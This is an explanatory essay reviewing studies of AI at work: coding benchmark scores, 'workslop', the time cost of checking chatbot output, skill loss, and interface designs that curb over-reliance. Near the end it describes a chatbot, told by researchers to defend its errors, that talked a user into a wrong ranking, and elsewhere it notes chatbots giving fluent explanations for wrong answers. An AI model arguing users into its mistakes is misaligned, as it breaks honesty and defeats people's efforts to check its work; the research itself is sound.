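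Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger and stricter tasks. More than 20 open-source developers based the tasks on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours writing each one. A model gets no marks for a task if it fails any requirement that would block a merge. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets and how important they are.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

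A score of 49% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the changes. Suppose one model passes every blocking requirement on 50 of 100 tasks and averages 98% on those. Another does so on 70 tasks and averages 70% on those. Both score 49%, but the second has written 20 more changes that a maintainer might accept.

Many of the criteria concern things the user did not mention. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A model that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user asked, but the program is still faulty. Cognition considers models very good at following detailed instructions and much weaker at working out what a short request implies. GPT-4 had a similar problem with the brand task, where the right answer depended on details outside the obvious source.

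The scores probably understate the quality of AI's everyday code. Cognition deliberately made the tasks difficult, and in 80% of them the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Checks had often found subtle problems in the original changes, so code that people wrote and maintainers accepted might not get full marks either. FrontierCode also tests the AI without a developer, who might correct its mistakes or miss them.

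### Workslop

Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to fix. It might be a long report with no clear conclusion, or code that doesn't fit the rest of the program. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term. BetterUp is a leadership coaching company, as noted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), and sells services it presents as a solution to the problem.

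The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each case took about two hours to deal with. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of the workslop came from peers, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

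BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. These figures match if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $74 a month. If it applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million a year.

Even that may greatly overstate the cost of AI. In February 2026, AB, a magazine for accountants, reported that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, the extra cost is about a sixth of that, or $31 a month for each person affected.

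The 20-minute figure is also a guess about what would have happened without AI, and people often get such guesses wrong about their own work. Recipients also had to judge whether AI had produced a document, and may have attributed some ordinary bad writing to it. The survey is good evidence that many workers feel burdened by colleagues' use of AI, but weak evidence of how much time or money is lost.

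### One report, from author to recipient

The time an author saves can still be less than the time other people lose. Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to write a sales report and finishes 40 minutes early. The report gives growth as 14% when it was 4%. Her manager copies the figure into slides for a budget meeting, where five people spend 15 minutes discussing how to use money the company doesn't have. Someone from finance then spends 30 minutes tracing the error, and the manager spends 20 minutes correcting the slides.

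| | Minutes saved or lost |
|---|---|
| Analyst writes the report | +40 |
| Five people discuss the wrong figure | −75 |
| Finance traces the error | −30 |
| Manager corrects the slides | −20 |
| **Team** | **−85** |

If a survey asks the analyst how much time AI saved her, she can truthfully answer 40 minutes, and she may never hear about the 125 minutes her colleagues lost. Her manager could have caught the error, but managers in the experiment on "AI employees" missed most of the planted errors.

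One bad report isn't reason enough for the analyst to stop using the chatbot, because the team still saves time overall if fewer than about one report in three contains an error that wastes this much time. If p is the share of her reports with such an error, the team breaks even when 125 × p = 40, so p = 0.32. But if the wrong figure leads the company to order too much stock and takes 20 hours of work to put right, the limit falls to one report in 30.

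The analyst can also prevent the loss with less effort than anyone else. She has the sales data open and could check the figure in a minute or two, while her colleagues first have to suspect that something is wrong.

### How readers judge the author

Poor work can damage the author's reputation as well as waste the recipient's time. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that, in the BetterUp survey, people who had received workslop saw the colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable than before. That judgment may be fair if the work was bad.

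The result concerns work that recipients thought was bad, so it doesn't show how they judge colleagues who use AI well. Readers can also think too highly of AI-assisted work. In the BCG experiment, AI made even wrong recommendations more coherent, so a reader who judged them by style could have overrated the consultants who wrote them.

Employees who worry about their reputation have a reason to hide their use of AI, even when they have used it carefully. If they hide it, their managers won't know which reports might contain a chatbot's errors, and the fluent writing will make those errors harder to suspect.

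## Judgement and skill without the assistant

Someone can write a good sales report with a chatbot and still struggle to write the next one alone. She may have thought less while she worked, learned less from the work, or lost a skill she once had. Each of these effects needs a different kind of study, though people often treat them as one.

| Effect | How to show it |
|---|---|
| Thinking less during a task | Compare how people work with and without AI |
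| Learning less from a task | Assign AI at random while people learn something new, then test everyone without it |
| Losing a skill | Test people who already have the skill, assign AI at random for months, then test everyone again without it |

Suppose two beginners each score 20 out of 100 on a test of spreadsheet skills. A month later, the one who practised alone scores 60 and the one who used a chatbot scores 40. The chatbot user has probably learned less but has not lost any skill. An experienced analyst whose score falls from 80 to 70 after using a chatbot has lost some skill, and the chatbot is a likely cause if similar analysts who didn't use one still score 80.

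### Thinking less during a task

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them, for example by checking an answer against another source.

For each task, participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking changed with each extra point of confidence. The last column applies that change to someone who would otherwise report critical thinking 60% of the time.

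| One point more confidence in | Change in odds | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −50% | 43% |
| Their own ability to do it without AI | +30% | 66% |
| Their own ability to evaluate the AI's output | +36% | 67% |

People's general trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers took these ratings into account. Some participants gave practical reasons for not thinking critically. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, which left little time to consider the AI's answers.

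The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. They may be most confident in AI on simple tasks, which need less thought anyway. Participants also chose their own examples, and 72% of participants were under 35. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were satisfied with the answer. Someone who accepts a summary after reading it and recognising that it is right may not remember judging it.

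Brain recordings avoid the problems of self-report but are hard to interpret. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

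The name suggests harm that appears later, but there is little evidence of it. ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session. In a published comment on the ChatGPT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

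Weaker connectivity is not a sign of damage either. Asking for an essay is a different task from composing one, so we should expect brain activity to differ. People are also likely to forget sentences they did not write. The study is reasonable evidence that people think less about an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but it can't show that they became worse writers.

### Learning less from a task

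*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested learning directly. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write full solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

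The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. They were not clearly faster on average, but all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. They also said they had learned more. So people may notice that they learn less with AI, even though METR's developers did not notice that it slowed them down.

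Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
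| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check code or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix errors may have been struggling from the start, and that could explain their low scores better than the requests do. The overall difference between the AI group and the others is more reliable because the researchers assigned AI at random. But everyone took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last.

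A longer trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 high-school students, found a similar drawback. Rismanchian and colleagues report that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without it, but then did 17% worse in an exam without AI.

### Mathematics students since ChatGPT

The study of ALEKS, the mathematics platform described near the start, looks for the same effect outside an experiment. Students' time on word problems fell relative to their time on graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. Over eleven quarters, the fall reached 31.3% in high school, more than in college, but only 9.0% in middle school. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change.

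To find out whether students were also learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues used results from a college placement test. They analysed only questions the test software had assigned at random, because it normally chooses questions to suit each student. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, a supervised student's odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, that would mean a fall to about 64%.

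When nobody supervised the test, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same question from 70% to 81%. Students would seem to have improved if their colleges looked only at the unsupervised results.

The supervised decline is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. The researchers also could not see who used AI, and the students who finished practice problems faster were not the ones who took the placement test. The study therefore does not quite show that students finished faster and learned less as a result.

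Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can identify for the whole pattern. But the two changes in test results could have separate causes. For example, a decline in students' reading could have lowered their scores on supervised word problems, while cheating raised the unsupervised scores. That decline would have had to start at about the time ChatGPT appeared, because results on the two kinds of problem had followed similar trends until then. AI is the more likely explanation, and it also fits the results of the randomised trials.

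### Asking for answers or explaining one's thinking

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examines which ways of using a chatbot are associated with better performance afterwards. People solved a board-game puzzle with an assistant based on GPT-5.5, then tried similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that errors in its advice would have little effect on the results.

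In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. In the second, 111 people played Othello, a game won by finishing with the most discs on a 64-square board. Another 100 people played Othello without AI. The table shows correlations between what the Othello players wrote to the assistant and how many discs they finished with.

| Share of messages in which people | Discs with the assistant | Discs later, without it |
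|---|---|---|
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asked for a move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Participants who asked the assistant for moves tended to do better while they had it and worse afterwards. One began with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged only 24 alone. Another explained a plan that depended on White being unable to take a corner. Because the player had explained this, the assistant could point out that White could take the corner along a diagonal, and the player realised that diagonal lines counted. This player averaged 36 discs alone, the joint highest score in the study.

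The correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in players' rankings, and explaining one's thinking may not be the cause. People who study the board closely may both write more about it and play better. The researchers adjusted for how skilled players were before using the assistant, but their measures of skill barely predicted performance even among people without AI. They also found that rewording real messages changed the assistant's replies, but they did not test whether it would change how well people played later.

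On average, using the assistant did not harm later play. The AI group finished the unassisted games with 0.25 more discs than people who had never had AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group still felt more successful in those games. Players' views of the assistant could also be misleading. One player lost the assisted game badly, called the advice "not helpful" and then tied for the highest score without it.

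Finished work doesn't show how much someone has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Two users could submit equally good programs even if one had used AI to support practice and the other to avoid it. Yao compared the site's records with entry to international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors. The results were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. The records can't confirm how any particular person used AI.

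### Losing a skill already held

None of these studies shows that anyone lost a skill. The programmers were new to Trio, and Li and colleagues excluded people who considered themselves skilled at the games. Very little direct evidence exists on whether chatbots weaken existing skills. Collecting it would mean asking experienced workers to do without AI for months, and METR struggled to find developers who would give it up for even half their tasks.

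Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because it gave consultants technical abilities that they did not keep without it. Neither finding shows that AI weakened people's own skills, since someone who scores 50 alone, 70 with AI and 50 alone again is no worse than before.

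There is still reason to expect some skills to fade. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice that routine work gave them. How far this applies to chatbots depends on how much practice people give up. An editor who uses one for a tenth of her articles still gets plenty of practice on the rest.

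A 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review* extends this concern to managers' judgement, though it offers a theory and no measurements of managers. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes the argument by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues that managers develop practical wisdom through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with people. AI, they argue, has no such experience and cannot grasp the social and emotional side of a workplace. If managers under time pressure use it as a shortcut, they may stop asking questions and seeking other views, and so gradually lose the ability to judge such situations themselves. The researchers call this "epistemic de-skilling".

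The weakest premise is that AI will replace the experiences that build judgement. A manager who asks a chatbot how to handle a dispute may skip a difficult conversation with her staff, but using it to draft a budget may give her more time for such conversations. The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Some participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues said lack of time kept them from thinking critically, but Shaw and Nave found that a time limit did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

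Lindebaum and colleagues also argue that AI can strengthen managers' judgement, most likely when they know they will have to defend their decisions. A manager who has to justify a redundancy, for example, will notice what the AI has not explained and work it out herself. This is plausible, but it assumes she can see the gaps. Chatbots produce fluent explanations even for wrong answers, and she could ask one to write her defence as well. To test this, researchers could require randomly chosen managers to defend their decisions in person for several months, then compare how well they and the other managers handle new cases without AI.

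### Copying text and working on one's own ideas

People may also lose confidence in a skill they still have. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. About 270 professionals did a writing task related to their jobs. The researchers told some to write without AI, some to develop their own ideas with it, and some to copy and paste its text. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

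After the first task, people who had copied AI text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who had written alone. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such tasks without AI. People who had worked on their own ideas with AI gave ratings similar to those of people who had written alone.

People who copied the AI's text enjoyed the first task more and were more satisfied with the result. But after writing the second text themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with it than people who had written both texts alone. They may have compared their own writing with the AI's polished version. Their lower confidence and sense of meaning also lasted through the second task, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show that these feelings persist at work.

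The ratings measure feelings rather than skill. They are consistent with the earlier finding that access to a chatbot raises confidence, because Shaw and Nave asked about answers people had given with its help. A person can be more confident in the answers she gives with a chatbot and still be less sure that she could manage without it.

In a conference poster, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also reported that AI reduced the sense of ownership and meaning among 408 participants, though less for those who were satisfied with their jobs. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a survey of 1,923 adults in which people who challenged AI's answers or added their own research felt more confident and had a stronger sense of authorship. This is only a correlation, and confident people may be more willing to challenge a chatbot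 in the first place.

If copying does lower confidence, it could encourage more copying, since the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues reported less critical thinking on tasks they felt less able to do alone. After surveying 299 science and technology students, Choudhuri and colleagues proposed a similar cycle in which delegating weakens students' abilities, which makes them rely on AI more, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to show such a cycle.

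### If the assistant is always available

Losing a skill may not matter much if the assistant is always available. Someone who always has a calculator loses little by forgetting long division. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this point. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily correct small syntax errors with AI or a web search.

The argument also gets stronger as chatbots improve. Suppose Ben, from the example near the start, gets out of practice and corrects only 10% of a chatbot's wrong answers instead of 30%. He still replaces 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. If the chatbot is right on 50 of 100 questions, his score falls from 60 to 50. If it is right on 95, his score falls only from 87 to 86, and he would do better to accept all its answers.

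But having the chatbot available doesn't replace the skill Ben has lost, because he needs that skill when the chatbot is wrong. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI fell furthest behind on finding faults, which they would need to do to check AI-written code. Writing about its trial, Anthropic also argues that people still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where mistakes are serious. Ben could ask a second AI system to check the first, but people are especially likely to accept a wrong answer when two systems agree on it.

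AI also lets people do work they never had the skill to do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Without AI, they might not have done that work at all. But Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep improving their judgement as they take on harder tasks.

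Some skills are more important to keep than others. A worker who writes sales reports with a chatbot can safely forget how to format a table. She should be more careful to keep her ability to spot an implausible figure, such as 14% growth in a year when two large customers left, because without it she may see no reason to check the report.

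## Getting users to check

In the earlier example of the sales figure, checking was worthwhile because it was likely to save more time than it cost. The general rule is:

p × c × L > C

Checking a chatbot's answer is worthwhile when p × c × L > C, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, c is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the time lost if nobody catches it, and C is the time the check takes. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and a five-minute check catches 70% of the errors. If an error would waste 60 minutes, each check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 60 = 4.2 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes. If an error would waste 200 minutes, each check saves an average of 14 minutes, so it is worth doing.

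But users decide whether to check based on what they believe the error rate is, not the real rate. Someone who thinks only 2% of the answers are wrong will expect the second check to save 2.8 minutes and will skip it too. They would start checking only when an error could waste about six hours, although checking is worthwhile once an error could waste about 71 minutes.

A check can also do harm if the user rejects a right answer, as Ben did. Suppose she wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and spends an hour redoing each one. That adds an average of 2.7 minutes to each check, which reduces the net benefit of the second check from 9 minutes to 6.3.

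The person who checks may not be the one who benefits. When the analyst in the earlier example put a wrong growth figure in her report, her colleagues lost 125 minutes and she lost none. With the same 10% error rate and 70% catch rate, a five-minute check by the analyst would save her colleagues almost nine minutes on average but save her no time.

Each way of getting people to check changes part of this calculation. Wording that matches a model's confidence can correct the user's estimate of p. Payment with feedback makes her bear more of the loss, while the "AI employee" label may make her feel less responsible for it. Sources and explanations can make checking easier or more effective. Designers can also add steps that make people think before they accept an answer, so that users do some of the work of checking even if they wouldn't have chosen to.

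### What checking costs

Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, surveyed 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia through its Work AI Institute. They reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which Crick (2026) describes in *Botsitting* as giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors. They also said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*.

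If the workers had not already subtracted the time spent botsitting, their real saving was under five hours. Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the study, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim. People Matters reports that supervising, reviewing and correcting took up 37% of the time workers spent on AI, about the same as using it to produce work. If that 37% corresponds to the 6.4 hours, they spent about 17 hours a week on AI in total.

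These figures don't show that workers check too much, because botsitting also includes supplying background information and rerunning prompts, and the survey did not measure how many errors anyone caught. Glean also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools meant to give AI more of a company's context. Eberly notes in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* that 75% of the workers said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of it. Time spent on supervision could explain part of that gap, but so could workers overestimating their own gains.

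Official figures suggest smaller time savings. In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) asked people who had used AI at work that week how much longer they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Glean's average covers a narrower group of workers, and a few very large answers could have raised it, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict. But for a worker who saves two hours a week, 6.4 hours of supervision would take more time than AI saves.

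A paper Crick co-wrote in the *Journal of Computer Information Systems* treats botsitting as hidden work that makes AI output reliable and useful. This view is helpful because an employer who counts the hours AI saves, but not the hours people need to check its output, may set deadlines that leave no time for checking.

In some jobs, checking an answer takes far longer than producing it. A chatbot can propose ten scientific hypotheses in a minute, but testing one in a laboratory may take months. Saving time on the early stages of research doesn't by itself shorten the later ones.

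People may also be unable to check the answers they most need help with. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The surveys included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT, and those who did said whether they thought its solution was right and whether they could prove it.

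Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that the solution was right exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than that belief, so some seem to have accepted solutions they knew they couldn't check.

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from finding solutions to verifying them. The evidence for this shift is weak. Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three rounds, and the researchers ran no statistical tests and had no group without AI. People also found hard solutions difficult to verify long before ChatGPT. The study relied on participants' word that they could prove a solution and did not test whether they could.

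By the third round, about 70% of the participants said they used AI to check whether work was correct, up from 52% in the first. This can be worthwhile because it takes so little time. Suppose a second chatbot takes one minute to check an answer and catches 30% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong and each missed error wastes 60 minutes, the check saves 1.8 minutes on average, whereas the five-minute check by a person took more time than it saved. However, the second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first, and the user may then be more confident in a wrong answer than before.

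### Sources and explanations

A good source makes checking faster. If a chatbot links its sales figure to the right page of the report, a five-minute check might take one minute. The check would then be worth doing even when an error would waste only an hour, because it would save an average of 4.2 minutes for the one minute spent. A user who doesn't open the link gets no benefit from it, and may assume because it's there that someone has already checked the figure.

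Explanations are quicker to use than sources because the user doesn't have to leave the chatbot, but they come from the same model as the answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with help from either search results or a language model's explanations. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong.

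The researchers then had the model explain why each claim might be true and why it might be false. These contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance, but people who read them did not do significantly better than people with search results. Giving people both search results and an explanation was no better than giving them search results alone. The models of 2023 made more mistakes than current ones, but a wrong explanation from a better model may be even harder to recognise.

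A newer experiment suggests that the form of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and had them type their own diagnoses. One group had no AI. The other three each got a different form of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

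In the table, "wrong" and "right" refer to the model's diagnosis, or to the first one on its list. The table gives ranges because the researchers separated cases by whether the explanation was also right.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists rejected a right diagnosis | 10–19% | 12–25% | 6–9% |
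| Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists given the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those given the list, but about as often as those given a single diagnosis. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept more right answers.

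GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists in that group had better advice. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, but it had no clear advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The model got only four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning, so the 30% figure depends heavily on those four.

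The failure of the five-diagnosis list is more surprising, because physicians commonly consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist may stop looking for a sixth. The model also made errors on different cases in each format, and radiologists might have made some of the same errors without it.

Step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as many as the single diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for text length and the time radiologists took, the gain over having no AI fell to 4.6 points. Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a company relying on those ratings would not have learned which worked best. GPT-4 alone still did better than any of the groups.

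### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, some people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

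These steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The experiment used short decisions with a single recommendation, and it predates chatbots that can write whole reports. It is therefore better evidence that such steps can work than that they suit how people use chatbots now.

Answering first gives users something to compare with the AI's answer. If the worker with the sales report had noted the growth figure herself, she would have seen that 14% was wrong. Answering first also uses up some of the time the chatbot was meant to save. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites research by Zhi and colleagues in which people who started a task alone before getting a chatbot's help could show better critical thinking if they had enough time.

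Some evidence also supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which physicians became more accurate if they saw a computer's suggestions before forming their own ideas, but gained little from seeing them afterwards. The two findings may not conflict. An early suggestion helps if it is right and misleads if it is wrong, so seeing it first becomes a better policy as the AI improves. A physician who has already made a diagnosis is less likely to be misled by a bad suggestion, but she may also keep her own mistake when the suggestion is good.

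### Reviewing the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan before carrying out a long task. Flaws are easier to fix in the plan than in the finished report, but users can accept a bad plan as readily as a bad answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would make users more careful.

They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the five plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. One had a wrong step, one lacked an important step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants then had to do one of the following before giving their final verdict:

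- click a button to proceed
- choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed
- choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed
- answer both kinds of question

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who considered what could go wrong accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was too large to be likely by chance, but neither group differed clearly from people who just clicked the button. This comparison therefore doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who looked for assumptions also rejected the fewest sound plans, though those differences could be due to chance.

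Ghosh and colleagues also report results adjusted for differences between people and tasks, which seem to contradict the unadjusted results because the order is exactly reversed. After adjustment, participants judged the work correctly in 33% of cases if they looked for assumptions, 42% if they answered both questions, 52% if they just clicked and 58% if they considered what could go wrong.

The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake, with error rates reported as accuracy. People also did better on the tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results. If the labels are swapped, looking for assumptions cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a large benefit, but if they are right, it made people much worse. Either way, one of the paper's tests shows a clear difference from just clicking and another does not, so designers should wait until the experiment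 has been repeated before adopting this method.

Looking for assumptions did not make the tasks feel more demanding overall. Participants found answering both questions most helpful, but this did not clearly reduce over-reliance. The published results don't compare how long each group took.

In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the researchers asked about assumptions, the participant returned to a step in the plan and noticed that it seemed to depend on the AI having information that was not in the material. A question like this may help most when a user is willing to check but doesn't know where to look.

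### Friction in the conversation

Friction is anything in an interface that deliberately slows or limits what a user does. Chen and Gero tested six kinds in a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words: one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that each answer was their own.

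| What users had to do | Rise in ownership compared with an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +1.92 |
| Write their own tentative answer first | +1.04 |
| Hold down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 |
| Reveal the reply again every 15 seconds | +1.21 |
| Work with one sentence per reply | +1.38 |
| Answer questions, because the chatbot gave no answers | +2.25 |
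| Write alone, without a chatbot | +2.71 |

Most of the frictions also helped people remember what they had written. With the ordinary chatbot, people scored 0.38 out of 1 for recalling their text after doing arithmetic problems, and the chatbot that only asked questions raised this by 0.40. Writing a tentative answer first made no clear difference to recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had given their own view could still adopt the finished text the chatbot then produced.

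People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word rule added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the time. With every kind of friction, people took longer on average than when they wrote alone. Someone who only wants to write a short paragraph of her own would do better without the chatbot.

All six frictions also made people more frustrated. The 20-word rule and the 15-second limit increased frustration about three times as much as answering first did. Participants also got around the 20-word rule without any extra thought. One padded prompts with strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

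The experiment did not measure how many wrong answers people accepted or how many right ones they rejected. Memory and a sense of ownership are poor substitutes for those measures, because a user can remember a wrong sales figure perfectly and may be less willing to question a report that feels like her own. The results are better evidence about learning and authorship than about checking.

### Detecting over-reliance from mouse and keyboard use

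Friction would be less annoying if it appeared only when someone was relying on a chatbot too much. Liu and colleagues, whose planted-error experiment is described near the start, looked for signs of over-reliance in how people used their mouse and keyboard.

A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping pieces of 10 to 60 seconds and trained a model to condense each piece into a short list of numbers, so that similar sequences of actions had similar numbers. They then grouped similar pieces and kept the groups whose link with over-reliance also held in data they had set aside. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed this test, and 18 of those showed clearly high or low over-reliance.

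Frequent copying and pasting was one sign of over-reliance. The researchers also found four others:

- People who over-relied less often spent time reading the task at the start, before using the chatbot.
- In a task that involved ranking 15 survival items, people who over-relied more went back to the chatbot for nearly every item. Those who over-relied less read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
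- When summarising an article, people who over-relied more scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks of text, while the others placed the cursor carefully and edited individual words.
- Some people who over-relied more paused for a long time and then asked the chatbot a follow-up question.

The last sign is the most interesting, because these people seem to have noticed that something might be wrong. One disagreed with the chatbot's ranking, discussed it with the chatbot and was convinced by its reasons. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so an ordinary one might have backed down more easily. Still, users who check an answer by asking the chatbot that produced it may only get a better argument for the same mistake.

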